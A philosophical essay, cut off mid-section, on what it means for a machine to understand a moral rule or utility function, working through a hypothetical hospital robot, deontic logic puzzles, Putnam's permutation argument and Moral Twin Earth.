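# What it means for a computer to understand a moral rule or a utility function

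## The question and four senses of understanding

Machine ethics is a field of computer science and philosophy that studies how to build machines whose behaviour stays within moral limits. One approach is to write moral rules into a program. Another is to have the program work out which of its available actions would have the best consequences. In both cases, the program handles symbols or numbers that stand for moral matters, such as deception or well-being. People disagree about whether a machine could understand what they stand for, partly because "understand" can mean several different things.

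Consider a robot on a hospital ward that brings medicines and answers patients' questions. The hospital has installed the rule "do not deceive the patient". A second version of the robot has no such rule and is instructed to choose the action that leads to the highest patient well-being. A patient asks whether her scan was clear, and it was not.

The first version of the rule is "if a reply would deceive the patient, discard it", which has the form "if X, do Y". Running that line of code is easy once something else has determined whether a reply is deceptive. But suppose the reply is "the doctor hasn't mentioned anything to worry about". If the doctor hasn't visited yet, the reply is true, but the patient may still conclude that she is well. To classify the reply as deceptive, the robot needs some record of what the patient believes and what she is likely to conclude, which the rule does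 not supply.

The second version assigns a number v(a) to each action a. Suppose it assigns 4 to telling her the result now, 6 to saying that the doctor will come at noon to discuss it, and 7 to saying that the scan was clear. The program compares the numbers and picks the action with the highest one, which is the lie. Whether that is a mistake depends on whether 7 correctly measures how well she will fare, and comparing the numbers can't establish that. The program would run the same way if the numbers were the hospital's expected revenue.

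In *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023), Jakob Stenseke mainly examined how many steps a computer needs to solve ethical problems. Rules of the form "if X, do Y" seem to need few steps, because a machine with a stored action for every possible input only has to look up the right one. Stenseke pointed out that this works only if the input the machine classes as X really is X, and Y is an appropriate response in every instance of X. He considered both conditions immensely hard to satisfy. For a self-driving car, "do not harm others" translates fairly well into avoiding collisions, but a social robot in a classroom could cause harm in ways that nobody has listed. The safest way for a machine to comply with the rule may be to do nothing.

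Stenseke argued that formal logic does not remove the difficulty. A logician can say precisely when a sentence is true relative to a model, and a computer scientist can say precisely which changes of state an instruction produces, but in such cases the task of linking the model to reality "is circumvented". He noted that agents who calculate consequences face the same problem, and asked, without answering, what it is for a computational system to "understand" what a certain utility really is. His statement of the choice problem, in which a program receives a set of actions and returns the one with the largest v(a), is deliberately neutral about what utility is. It could be well-being, satisfied preferences or reduced suffering, as long as a number can represent it. That neutrality is reasonable when counting computational steps, but it does not explain what understanding a utility would involve.

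There are machines for which the link to reality is simple. Stenseke imagines a toaster with sensors that can tell whether a slice is under-baked, baked or burnt. For this toaster "this toast is bad!" expresses a plain fact about the state of the toast. The example works because the toaster has very few states to deal with and somebody decided beforehand which of them count as bad. (A customer who likes her toast burnt already makes trouble for it.)

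Moral situations rarely come with the relevant facts already sorted out. *Information, Ethics, and Computers* (Stahl, 2004) describes someone who pushes an old lady off the pavement into the street. A reckless skater may have been coming, she may have asked for the push, or the person may have wanted a lorry to hit her. A utilitarian, who judges acts by the welfare they produce, and a follower of Kant, who asks whether the agent's principle could hold for everyone, both need to know which facts matter before they can assess the push. Stahl argued that computers cannot select those facts because they process data without access to its meaning. He wrote long before today's language models and limited his claim to the computers of his time.

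### Syntax, semantics and interpretation

The syntax of a formal language determines which strings of symbols count as sentences, and a set of inference rules determines which sentences one may derive from others. A machine can apply both by checking the shapes of the symbols. Semantics concerns what the symbols stand for and when the sentences are true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Theory* describes an interpretation as the information one has to add to a sentence for it to express something true or false. If an interpretation makes the sentence true, logicians call it a model of the sentence.

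Here is a version of the robot's rule, leaving aside how a logic should treat a word like "forbidden":

For every u and p, if Deceives(u, p), then Forbidden(u).

In the interpretation the hospital intends, u ranges over things the robot might say and p over patients. "Deceives" is the set of pairs in which the utterance would deceive the patient, and "Forbidden" is the set of utterances the hospital does not allow. Under this interpretation, the sentence is either true or false. In another interpretation, u and p range over whole numbers, "Deceives(u, p)" means that u is twice p, and "Forbidden(u)" means that u is even. The sentence is true under this interpretation, and a program that derives Forbidden(6) from Deceives(6, 3) performs the same steps as one that vetoes a lie.

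Logicians call such a reading an unintended model. Further rules would exclude the one about even numbers, but they could never single out the ward, since one can always swap the patients and utterances for other objects arranged in the same pattern. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the geometer Moritz Pasch recognized in 1882 that the axioms of geometry relate "point" and "line" without giving the meaning of either word. Another encyclopedia article, also called *Model Theory*, shows that even nonsense can be interpreted, using Lewis Carroll's "The mome raths outgrabe" as its example. A logician need only supply one set of things that count as mome raths and another of things that have outgribben.

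English labels in a program make this easy to forget. In 1976, the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained about "wishful mnemonics", such as naming the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) quotes him as saying that a researcher who does this is "(until proven innocent) merely begging the question". It is easy to make the same error with a symbol called DECEIVES. If an engineer renamed that symbol G0047 throughout the ward robot's code, the robot would behave exactly as before.

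Numbers need an interpretation as much as words do. A utility function assigns higher numbers to the outcomes an agent prefers. When results are uncertain, the usual practice is to multiply each outcome's number by its probability and add the results. Economists and decision theorists have proved that such a function exists for any agent whose preferences are orderly enough. The numbers rank outcomes by the agent's preferences, and it is a further claim that this ranking measures well-being.

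Many current systems run on language models and contain no symbol such as DECEIVES that a programmer wrote. A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next word or piece of a word in a text, and usually trained further on human or automated feedback. A hospital could give such a system its rule in plain English. Whatever idea of deception the system has comes from training, and researchers have to look inside the network or study its behaviour to find out what that idea is.

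### Four things "understanding" can mean

Someone who says the ward robot understands its rule might mean that the rule's symbols have an interpretation, that the robot has internal states about deception and patients, that it grasps why the rule holds and can therefore apply it to new cases, or that the rule motivates it to act. A system can have any of the first three kinds of understanding without having the next.

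Having an interpretation is the least demanding of the four senses, though not every program has one. McDermott (1978), in *Tarskian Semantics, or No Notation Without Denotation!*, discussed a reasoning system in which the symbol SHOW marked goals but had no settled meaning. He imagined an insurance company using it with a rule that apparently meant "if someone is interested in John Doe's health, cancel his policy". A general query about whose health is bad would trigger the rule and cancel John Doe's policy. With a proper interpretation, engineers can ask whether each rule is true and catch such accidents early.

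That benefit goes to the engineers. McDermott wrote that no one had claimed the semantics should be in a robot's head; it is "for our use". The first case is therefore a ward robot that cannot tell a deceptive reply from an honest one, although its manual carefully defines every symbol. The rule has an interpretation, but nothing in the robot is about deception, so staff must type in "Deceives(reply 12, patient 3)" before the rule has any effect.

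The problem of grounding is a separate dispute about what it takes for an internal state to be about something. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) discusses an example of the evidence people look for. Researchers found a pattern of activity in Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model from 2024, and linked it to the Golden Gate Bridge. The pattern appeared when the bridge came up in different descriptions, in different languages and in pictures, and it reached full strength only for that bridge. When the researchers forced the pattern to ten times its normal maximum, the model answered a question about its physical form by saying it was the bridge. A comparable finding for the ward robot would be an internal state that responds to misleading replies however they are worded and responds less strongly to jokes or honest mistakes. Altering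 that state would also change what the robot says.

A robot could have that and still have no idea what is wrong with deceiving people. The toaster has sensor states that track burnt toast, but no grasp of why anyone minds it. A robot on the ward might have a very good deception detector that can veto its actions. A patient joins a drug trial and agrees in advance not to be told whether her pills are real. The robot detects that it is about to leave her with a false belief and refuses to hand over the placebo. A nurse who knows that the rule protects patients' control over their own treatment would see that the patient's consent changes the case. Stenseke similarly observes that a person can follow a law or a divine command without any understanding of its moral rationale.

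The AI company Anthropic says it wants its Claude models to grasp the rationale for their rules. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out the character the company intends for the models, explains most of those rules. Anthropic hopes the model will understand its situation well enough to construct the rules itself and to find the best action in cases they fail to anticipate. The philosopher Alison Hills has worked out in some detail which abilities such a grasp requires.

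*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) compared marking schemes that people and leading models wrote for moral analyses of cases, and found that the models' schemes captured 83 to 89 per cent of the considerations in the human ones. This is evidence against Stahl's claim that computers cannot pick out what matters, at least when the case is described in writing. It is weaker evidence that the models reach their verdicts because of those considerations. A model may imitate the surface of moral reasoning without having stable commitments, a worry that *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) takes from Haas and colleagues and describes as a facsimile problem.

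Beckmann and Queloz divide understanding into three tiers, which overlap only partly with the four senses here, and none of which concerns motivation. Their conceptual tier (having a unified internal representation of a thing) and their state-of-the-world tier (connecting such representations into facts and tracking changes) both belong with having states about the right things. Their principled tier, in which a model stops relying on memorised facts and finds a compact rule that connects them, is closer to grasping a reason. But a model could find a compact rule that predicts which replies people call deceptive without grasping why deception is wrong.

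As an example of a system that grasps the reason but is not moved by it, suppose the hospital installs a language model that correctly explains why a given reply would wrong the patient, even in cases nobody has shown it. Its explanations appear on a screen in the staff room, but a separate program controls what the robot says and never receives them. Real systems are harder to classify. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) tested 13 language models and graded their moral explanations by stages of moral development, with appeals to general principle at the top. All 13 gave mostly top-stage explanations, but some gave them for choices that belonged to a low stage. This could be understanding without motivation. The paper's hypothesis is "moral ventriloquism", which suggests that the models reproduce the language of mature moral reasoning without doing the reasoning. In that case, they don't grasp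 the reason either.

How much "being moved" requires is also unsettled. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) separates the ability to identify and evaluate moral considerations from a stronger kind of competence that includes motivation, responsibility and concern for others, and concludes that current language models lack the stronger kind. Anthropic lists "genuine care and ethical motivation" among the things it hopes to cultivate. On a weaker reading, a rule moves a system whenever it reliably controls what the system does. The robot with the crude veto would then qualify, although it does not grasp the reason for the rule.

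The well-being version of the robot makes that thin reading seem too easy to satisfy. Its program always takes the action with the largest v(a), so the number controls its behaviour from the first day, before anyone has shown that the number is about well-being. If the engineers filled in v from patient satisfaction forms, the robot would tell the woman whatever patients rate most highly, and she might well give it the highest rating for telling her that the scan was clear.

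## What a formal semantics of obligation supplies

An engineer who writes the ward robot's rule with the predicate "Forbidden" treats being forbidden as a property of utterances, like being loud. Logicians usually apply such notions to whole sentences instead. Deontic logic, the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition, has an operator O that attaches to a sentence A, and OA means "it is obligatory that A". The Austrian philosopher Ernst Mally published an early system of this kind in 1926, but it had a serious flaw, since one could prove in it that whatever ought to be the case is the case. Georg Henrik von Wright revived the subject in 1951, and logicians soon gave it a semantics borrowed from the logic of necessity.

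### Acceptable worlds

On the usual account, a sentence is necessary if it is true in every possible world, where a possible world is a complete way things could be. Obligation involves fewer worlds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) describes a relation that links each world w to the worlds in which everything obligatory in w actually happens. It calls these worlds acceptable from w, though many logicians call them ideal. The truth condition for O is then:

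OA is true at w if and only if A is true at every world acceptable from w.

A is permitted at w if it is true in at least one acceptable world, and forbidden if it is true in none.

Take the patient whose scan was not clear. A small model of the robot's possible replies has three worlds:

- w1: the robot says that the scan was clear.
- w2: the robot tells her the result.
- w3: the robot says that the doctor will come at noon to discuss it.

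Let d stand for "the robot deceives the patient", which is true only at w1, and let w2 and w3 be the worlds that are acceptable from each of the three worlds. The hospital's rule becomes O¬d, "it is obligatory that the robot does not deceive the patient". This is true at w1 because the robot does not deceive the patient at w2 or w3. If w1 is the actual world, the robot has deceived the patient and the rule is still true, as it should be, because people and robots can violate obligations. Telling the patient the result is permitted but not obligatory, because the robot does so at w2 but not at w3.

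Two axioms give standard deontic logic its character:

K: O(A → B) → (OA → OB)

D: OA → ¬O¬A

According to axiom K, if A is obligatory, and it is obligatory that B holds whenever A does, then B is obligatory. This follows because A and "if A, then B" are both true in every acceptable world, so B is too. Axiom D excludes conflicting obligations, because every world has at least one world acceptable from it, and A and ¬A can't both be true there. The system also includes ordinary propositional logic and a rule that makes every logical truth obligatory, so it is obligatory that the robot either deceives the patient or doesn't. Logicians keep that rule mostly for technical convenience.

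Axiom D rules out conflicting obligations, but they can arise on a real ward. If the hospital adds the rule "follow the nurse's instructions", and a nurse tells the robot to say that the scan was clear, the robot's theory contains both O¬d and Od. Together with D, these produce a contradiction, from which everything follows in ordinary logic, including an obligation to switch off the lights. Broersen, Gabbay and colleagues (2013) consider the early systems unsuitable for analysing normative reasoning because they do not allow such conflicts (*Deontic Logic*).

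The three-world model also relies on two decisions made outside the logic. One is that w1 is unacceptable. If w1 were acceptable from itself, O¬d would be false there, and no axiom would be violated. The other is that the reply in w1 deceives the patient and the reply in w3 does not, which is the classification the robot needed help with. Even the explanation of the acceptability relation uses the word "obligatory", so nobody could learn from it what an obligation is.

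### Jørgensen's dilemma

The hospital installed a command, "do not deceive the patient", and it is odd to call a command true. Jørgensen (1938), in *Imperatives and logic*, built a puzzle out of this oddity. It consists of three claims that can't all be right:

1. Only sentences that can be true or false can serve as premises or conclusions of an inference.
2. Imperatives can't be true or false.
3. Some inferences have imperatives among their premises and as their conclusions.

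Jørgensen took the claim about premises and conclusions from the logic textbooks of his day, which defined inference as a passage from some judgements to another whose truth depends on theirs. In defence of the claim about imperatives, he considered "be quiet". One can obey it or ignore it, and one can think it justified or not, but he saw no sense in asking whether it is true and no way of checking. Yet he also found this inference as inescapable as any ordinary syllogism:

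Love your neighbour as yourself.
Love yourself.
Therefore, love your neighbour.

An inference from commands can be compelling whether or not the commands are good. Jørgensen remarked that "do not keep your promises" and "this is a promise of yours" lead to "do not keep this promise" just as compellingly as "keep your promises" leads to "keep this promise".

He mentioned that logicians could either widen the notion of inference, as Mally had tried to do, or pair every imperative with an indicative sentence and reason only with the indicatives. He credited the second idea to the philosopher Walter Dubislav, and a similar approach became mainstream. Broersen and colleagues distinguish a norm, which is neither true nor false, from a normative proposition, which describes what the norms require. As a normative proposition, "John ought to leave the room" can be a true description of John's situation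 under the rules in force.

On that reading, O¬d describes the hospital's rules. A program that evaluates it correctly has correct information about what the hospital requires, and the same program would also work for a hospital that required reassuring lies. Whether any moral sentence is true independently of such rules is a separate question.

### Ross's letter and Chisholm's neighbours

In 1941, the Danish philosopher Alf Ross pointed out a strange consequence of allowing ordinary inferences inside the O. If someone posts a letter, then someone posts it or burns it. This holds in every acceptable world, so standard deontic logic derives "it is obligatory to post the letter or burn it" from "it is obligatory to post the letter". A messenger who received only the derived obligation could fulfil it by burning the letter.

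Defenders of the standard system reply that the original obligation remains in force, so anyone who burns the letter instead of posting it still violates it. If burning the letter is also forbidden, every acceptable world contains a posted and unburnt letter. This seems right as a defence of the truth conditions, but it isn't much help to someone building a robot that treats each derived O-sentence as a job and crosses it off once the sentence inside is true. Such a robot could derive an obligation to "refrain from deceiving the patient or unplug her drip" from O¬d, then cross it off by unplugging the drip. In this semantics "obligatory" means "true in all the acceptable worlds", and a robot needs more than a description of those worlds to work out what to do.

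Von Wright's 1951 system applied obligation to acts. Valentin Goranko's *How deontic logic ought to be* describes how the success of possible-worlds semantics later encouraged a move from what an agent ought to do to what ought to be the case. In Goranko's view, the resulting standard systems made some of the old problems worse.

Roderick Chisholm's puzzle, from 1963, does more damage. It concerns a man called Jones whose neighbours need help:

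- It ought to be that Jones goes to help them.
- It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming.
- If he does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
- He does not go.

These sentences seem consistent, and none seems to follow from the others. With g for "Jones goes" and t for "he tells them", a natural translation is Og, O(g → t), ¬g → O¬t and ¬g. By axiom K, Og and O(g → t) give Ot. But ¬g and ¬g → O¬t give O¬t, and axiom D rules out having both Ot and O¬t.

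Writing the sentence about not telling them as O(¬g → ¬t) avoids the contradiction, but that formula already follows from Og. Given Og, Jones goes in every acceptable world, so any conditional beginning "if he does not go" is trivially true in those worlds. Og therefore also implies that it ought to be that if he does not go, he sets fire to their house.

The same difficulty arises once the ward robot has lied. It ought to correct itself, but in w2 and w3, the worlds acceptable from w1, it has deceived nobody and so issues no correction. By the standard truth condition, staying silent is therefore obligatory at w1. Nothing has gone wrong in the acceptable worlds, so they are a poor guide to what an agent should do when something has. Broersen and colleagues regard reasoning about such "contrary-to-duty" obligations as essential for autonomous agents, and they call the name "standard deontic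 logic" a misnomer because the system is no longer the standard.

The standard semantics only sorts worlds into acceptable and unacceptable, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Deontic Logic* points out, and a common repair is to rank them. We can add a world w4, in which the robot lies and then corrects itself, and rank it below w2 and w3 but above w1. "If the robot has deceived her, it ought to correct itself" is then true, because the robot corrects itself in w4, the best world in which it deceives her. In *Semantics for more plausible deontic logics*, Sven Ove Hansson likewise proposed basing deontic logic on a preference relation, with the principle that whatever is better than something permitted is itself permitted. He left open which type of preference would be best. A ranking is more useful to the robot than a list of acceptable worlds, but it requires the hospital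 to supply more information.

### Norms as pairs

Input/output logic, which David Makinson and Leendert van der Torre introduced in 2000, does without acceptable worlds. A norm is an ordered pair (x, y), where x is a fact and y is what becomes obligatory when x holds. Stenseke describes a version in which ordinary statements are true or false, while an agent can only comply with a norm or violate it. Here is a small set of norms for the ward:

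- (any situation, the robot does not deceive the patient)
- (the robot has deceived the patient, it corrects itself)
- (the robot has not deceived the patient, it issues no correction)

Suppose the input is "the robot has deceived the patient". In the simplest version of the logic, the program finds every pair whose condition follows from the input, collects the obligations, and adds their logical consequences. The ban on deceiving applies in any situation, so the output includes "the robot does not deceive the patient". It also includes "it corrects itself". The norm against needless corrections has no effect because its condition does not hold. Comparing the output with the facts shows that the robot has violated the ban on deceiving. Whether it complies with the norm on correcting itself depends on what it does next.

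More powerful versions feed the obligations back in as if they were facts. "The robot does not deceive the patient" then triggers the norm against needless corrections, so the robot is obliged both to correct itself and not to. In 2001, Makinson and van der Torre proposed handling such cases by using only sets of norms whose output is consistent with the known facts. This excludes the ban on deceiving, which the robot has already broken, and leaves the obligation to correct the lie.

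The program still allows Ross's inference because it adds the logical consequences of each obligation. If "post the letter" is an obligation, so is "post the letter or burn it".

The pairs at least offer an answer to Jørgensen, since a program can reason with them without treating them as true or false. This is compatible with Broersen and colleagues' classification of input/output logic as a logic of normative propositions. The pair about corrections has no truth value, but the statement "under these norms and given this deception, the robot ought to correct itself" does. A program can establish that the statement is true, but only if it receives the deception as an input.

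### Machines that reason about obligations

In 2006 Selmer Bringsjord, Konstantine Arkoudas and Paul Bello proposed building robots that act only when a proof shows the action to be permissible. In their main example, set in a hospital, one robot could switch off a patient's life support to obtain her organs for five other people, and a second could delay another patient's expensive pain medication to save money. The researchers wrote several candidate ethical codes in a deontic logic, along with statements about which combinations of actions lead to good or bad outcomes. An automated theorem prover then checked what followed from each code, but people had decided what the symbols for life support and for a good outcome meant.

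Bringsjord's group later developed the deontic cognitive event calculus, a language with operators for what an agent believes, knows, perceives and intends at a given time. In 2017, Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu and Bringsjord used it to formalise the doctrine of double effect, which sometimes lets an agent cause harm as a side effect of doing good but forbids using harm as a means. Their system could prove that diverting a runaway trolley from a group of people satisfies the doctrine and that pushing someone into its path does not.

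A language like this would improve the ward robot's rule. An engineer could define deceiving the patient, roughly, as saying something the robot believes is false with the intention that she believe it. (Misleading truths would need another clause.) The program could then apply the rule to replies that nobody had listed. The program would still need to find out what the patient believes. The definition therefore replaces one predicate that must be linked to the world with several, some of which may be easier to link.

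Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, divided the work between logic and observation. They start from an action plan, which consists of an agent's reasons C and the action A that the agent takes them to justify. An ethical principle then yields a "test proposition" that must be true if the plan is to be ethical. Their generalisation principle, which has its roots in Kant, yields:

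◇ₐ P( ∀x (C(x) ⇒ₓ A(x)) ∧ C(a) ∧ A(a) )

Here a is the agent, ⇒ₓ means that x regards the reasons as justifying the action, P means "it is physically possible that", and ◇ₐ means "a can rationally believe that". In words, the agent must be able to rationally believe that everyone could act on these reasons while the reasons still apply to the agent and the agent takes the action.

For example, an ambulance uses its siren and lights on every trip because they get it to its destination sooner. If every ambulance did this, drivers might stop making way, and the siren would no longer save any time. The researchers suggest using surveys or machine learning to find out how people would respond in such cases. The ward robot's lie would probably fail the same test. If robots told patients that their scans were clear whenever this would reassure them, patients would soon stop being reassured.

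Kim and colleagues use observation only to determine whether a test proposition is true, so that what people happen to value doesn't settle what is right. This sensibly gives machine learning a part in connecting the formulas to the world. But they borrow the notation of modal logic without giving it a formal semantics, which they consider unnecessary for their purposes. Someone also has to choose how to describe the plan. In their example of a shoplifter who takes a watch, they state the thief's reasons in terms of "an item on display in a shop", because it doesn't matter to the justification that the item is a watch. For a self-driving ambulance, they test the reasons of the software's designer.

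All these systems also have computational limits. A program can check a formula in a given model, such as the one with w1, w2 and w3, in a number of steps proportional to the size of the problem. Deciding whether a formula is true in every possible model is much harder. Stenseke reports that this problem is PSPACE-complete for several basic modal logics, meaning that a computer can solve it with a manageable amount of memory but, most computer scientists believe, not always in a manageable number of steps. Standard deontic logic is in the same class. Adding operators for the effects of programs makes the worst cases provably exponential, and no algorithm can decide every case for one fragment of a logic of agency, which expresses that someone sees to it that something happens. Decision problems for input/output logic are also intractable in the worst case, assuming that the complexity classes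 P and NP differ. One tractable deontic logic handles exceptions, but it can attach obligation and permission only to simple sentences and their negations. These are worst-case results, and engineers use logics with equally bad worst cases to verify software.

### The patient, the visitor and the lamp

One can swap the things on the ward for other objects and keep every rule true, however many rules the robot has. The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981) that a theory's meaning remains unsettled even when everyone agrees on which objects it is about.

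Suppose a ward contains only a patient, a visitor and a lamp. The robot has names for them (a, b and c) and four predicates. We then reinterpret every name and predicate at once, replacing the patient with the lamp, the visitor with the patient, and the lamp with the visitor.

| Symbol | Intended interpretation | Permuted interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| a | the patient | the lamp |
| b | the visitor | the patient |
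| c | the lamp | the visitor |
| Patient | true of the patient | true of the lamp |
| Lit | true of the lamp | true of the visitor |
| Visits | holds between the visitor and the patient | holds between the patient and the lamp |
| Protected | true of the patient | true of the lamp |

The robot's theory contains the sentence Visits(b, a). Under the intended interpretation, it means that the visitor is visiting the patient, which is true. In the permuted interpretation, b is the patient, a is the lamp, and "Visits" holds between exactly those two, so the sentence is also true. The theory also contains the rule "for every x, if Patient(x), then Protected(x)", where being protected means that the robot must not deceive the person. This rule remains true too, although it is now about the lamp.

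The same holds for every other sentence the robot could write with these symbols. A simple sentence keeps its truth value because the switch applies to both the object and the set it belongs to. Sentences built with "not", "and" or "if" depend only on the truth values of their parts, and "every" still ranges over the same three things. With the operator O added, every obligation that was true before the switch is still true afterwards, provided one makes the same switch in each possible world and leaves the acceptability relation unchanged. Putnam reinterpreted "a cat is on a mat" so that "cat" referred to cherries in some worlds, while the sentence kept its truth value in all of them.

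One reply is that the robot's camera connects the name a to the patient. Light bounces off the patient, reaches the sensor and causes the program to store a new entry under that name. The lamp does not cause the entry in this way. A causal theory of reference, on which a symbol stands for whatever causes its use in the right way, therefore rules out the permuted interpretation.

Putnam answered that this was "just more theory". We can add the sentence "the patient causes the entries under a" to everything else we believe, but "causes" is another predicate, so we can permute it too and make it hold between the lamp and the entries. The enlarged theory is then also true in the permuted interpretation.

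David Lewis objected in 1984 that this misunderstands the reply. The causal theorist claims that causes themselves fix reference, whether or not anyone describes them, not that a true sentence about causes does. Putnam thought this took for granted what he was questioning, which was how our word "cause" comes to pick out one relation among so many. In the robot's case, Lewis seems to have the stronger argument. An engineer can follow the cable from the camera to the memory, and that connection exists even if the robot has no word for causation. If Putnam's doubt is sound, it applies to the engineer's words as much as to the robot's, so it gives no special reason to deny understanding to machines.

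Even so, the causal reply explains the meaning of "patient" and "lamp" better than that of "obligatory". No light reaches the camera from w2 or w3, because they are events that could have happened on the ward but did not. If causes give the robot's O its meaning, they have to be actual ones, such as the managers who wrote the hospital's rules or the patients who complained about being lied to. An O linked only to the managers would be about hospital policy, and the hospital could make a lie acceptable by changing the policy.

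## Whether moral sentences have truth conditions a machine could compute

If the ward robot's O refers only to hospital policy, the robot can't yet say that deceiving a patient is wrong, because people also use "wrong" to criticise policies. Metaethics, which studies what moral talk means and whether any of it is true, offers several accounts of what is missing. Cognitivists hold that moral sentences express beliefs and can be true or false, so the robot would need some access to what makes them true. Expressivists hold that moral sentences express attitudes or plans, so the robot would need an attitude or a plan to express.

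A sentence can be true or false without anyone being able to find out which. A robot with the right sensors can check "the patient in bed 4 is asleep". "Julius Caesar sneezed on his tenth birthday" is also true or false, but no evidence survives. Even if cognitivists are right that sentences calling an act wrong are true or false, a machine might be unable to compute which they are.

### Tracking a moral property

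Stenseke pointed out that cognitivism adds no computational burden of its own. If moral terms have definite meanings, a program can check moral sentences against a model like any other sentences of the same logic. But someone would first have to collect and encode the moral facts and all their connections. People also still disagree strongly about what moral terms mean.

He also described cognitivists as holding that moral terms can express facts independent of anyone's mind. Some cognitivists deny that such facts exist. J. L. Mackie argued in 1977 that people use moral sentences to attribute objective properties to things, but that no such properties exist, a view known as error theory. If Mackie was right, a program that prints "false" whenever a sentence calls an act wrong never makes a mistake. Nobody would say that the program understands the word "wrong", so understanding it must take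 more than producing the correct truth values.

Moral realists think that some moral sentences are true, and naturalists among them identify wrongness with a property that the sciences could study. That would help engineers, who could define "wrong" in the robot's code as "leaves the patient worse off than another available reply" and then measure how patients fare.

G. E. Moore's 1903 open question argument applies to every definition of this kind. Someone who understands the word "bachelor" can't seriously wonder whether an unmarried man is a bachelor. But a nurse who knows that a lie left the patient no worse off can still wonder whether it was wrong, without misunderstanding the word "wrong". Moore concluded that moral words don't mean any natural property, and that "good" stands for a simple property that natural science can't study. Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, raises a related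 worry about machines that infer moral facts from measured health, happiness and welfare. People could follow such a machine's reasoning, but the measurements might not capture the full meaning of moral goodness.

The argument has a well-known weakness. An open question shows that two expressions differ in meaning, but they may still refer to the same thing. In 1700, a person could understand the word "water" and still wonder whether water was H₂O. In 1988 Richard Boyd used this point to defend naturalism. On his account, "good" refers to whichever natural property causally regulates people's use of the word, just as "water" refers to the stuff that people have been drinking and bathing in. *Against and For Ethical Naturalism* (2022) describes a version in which people once gave certain properties the names "right" and "wrong", and later speakers passed the names on, each intending to refer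 to whatever the previous speaker had referred to.

This would make moral terms easier to give to machines, because engineers would not have to define anything. The robot's camera connected the name a to the patient without a definition, and a similar connection could give "wrong" its reference. A language model learns the word from what people have written, so if some property regulated how people used it, that property would indirectly regulate how the model used it too. However, the model may have no intention to refer to what earlier speakers referred to.

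Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons attacked the causal account in the early 1990s with a thought experiment called Moral Twin Earth. It adapts an older one by Putnam, in which a distant planet has a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition. The people there call it "water", but their word refers to their own liquid, so if one of them says "water is not H₂O", she isn't contradicting anyone on Earth.

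For the moral case, *moral twin earth* (2011) supposes that the property of maximising happiness causally regulates the use of "right" on Earth. On Moral Twin Earth, people also use "right" to praise one another and decide what to do, but a different property regulates their use, such as conformity to certain duties. Horgan and Timmons suggested that the difference might come from temperament, with the twins feeling guilt more readily than we do and sympathy less readily. Suppose someone from Earth says it was right to lie to a patient because the lie made her happier, and a twin says it was not right. On the causal account, both statements can be true, since the speakers are discussing different properties. They ought to drop the argument once they discover this, as two chemists would with the two liquids. But they still seem to disagree about whether to lie to patients. Horgan and Timmons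 concluded that causal regulation does not give moral words their meaning.

Two hospitals could set up the same situation with robots. Staff at one correct their robot when patients fare badly, while staff at the other correct theirs when it breaks a promise or misleads someone. If the robots then give opposite verdicts on the same lie, the causal account implies that both may be correct. Even more strangely, it implies that the robot that learned from satisfaction forms could misjudge how a patient will rate a particular reply but couldn't be mistaken about what wrongness is. This is because "wrong" would refer to whatever had regulated its training. A nurse who told the robot that popular lies are wrong too would therefore be talking about a different property.

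Some naturalists answer that the speakers on the two planets don't really disagree. *The Intrapersonal Normative Twin Earth Argument*, published in 2024, avoids this reply by applying the objection to the concepts of a single thinker. A robot that moved from one hospital to the other and was slowly retrained there would be an example. The causal account implies that at some point the robot stopped thinking about one property and began thinking about another, even though it kept using "wrong" to rule out replies as before.

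Realists have usually either tried to explain away the intuition of disagreement or looked for a different account of moral language, according to *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth*. One such account, in *Goodness and Moral Twin Earth*, comes from Aristotle. It holds that "good" works as it does in "good knife", where the kind of thing sets the standard. A morally good person is good as a human being, and natural facts about human beings determine what that takes. A robot could apply the word to people if it knew enough about human life. It is less clear what the robot would mean by calling its own conduct good, because it is a different kind of thing.

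Another reply, proposed by Ralph Wedgwood in 2001, is that the role of moral words in practical reasoning fixes their meaning. Anyone who accepts that one act is a better thing to do than another is committed to preferring it, and "better" refers to the relation that makes such preferences correct. People on both planets use their moral words in this role, so they share a concept and at least one side is mistaken. Critics can object that "correct" is itself an evaluative word, which is a problem for anyone who hoped to explain in purely natural terms what moral words refer to.

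I think Wedgwood's reply fits the robots better than the causal account does.

 The robot that learned from satisfaction forms uses "wrong" to rule out replies, as the nurses do, so it shares their concept and is simply mistaken about which replies are wrong. A detector labelled WRONG that has no effect on any decision would not express the concept, whatever property it detected. (Whether a moral judgement must also motivate whoever makes it is a separate dispute.)

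Lu doubts that cognitivism in its usual form applies to machines, partly because a capable machine may have no beliefs in the human sense. Lu also argues that "natural" means something different for an AI system, whose basic entities are things like weights, tokens and reward signals. This second argument seems to confuse what a system consists of with what its words are about. A weather program's forecasts are about rain, even though the program consists of numbers and instructions.

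Lu's comparison with board games is more helpful. When Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, observers credited its search speed and its programmers' judgement. AlphaGo found Go moves that professionals went on to study, and people began to credit it with insight. Lu suggests that a machine could earn similar credit in ethics if it handled new cases in new ways and people learned from it. But the rules of Go determine who has won, so the result of a game could show whether AlphaGo's unusual moves had worked. There would be no such result to check a machine's surprising moral view against, so people would have to judge its reasons.

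### Rice's theorem and moral disagreement

Stenseke also considers the sceptical answer that moral meaning is undecidable. A yes-or-no problem is undecidable if no algorithm gives the correct answer in every instance. The standard example is the halting problem, which is the problem of deciding whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm solves it. For any program claimed to solve it, one could write a second program that runs the first on the second program's own code and then does the opposite of what the first predicts.

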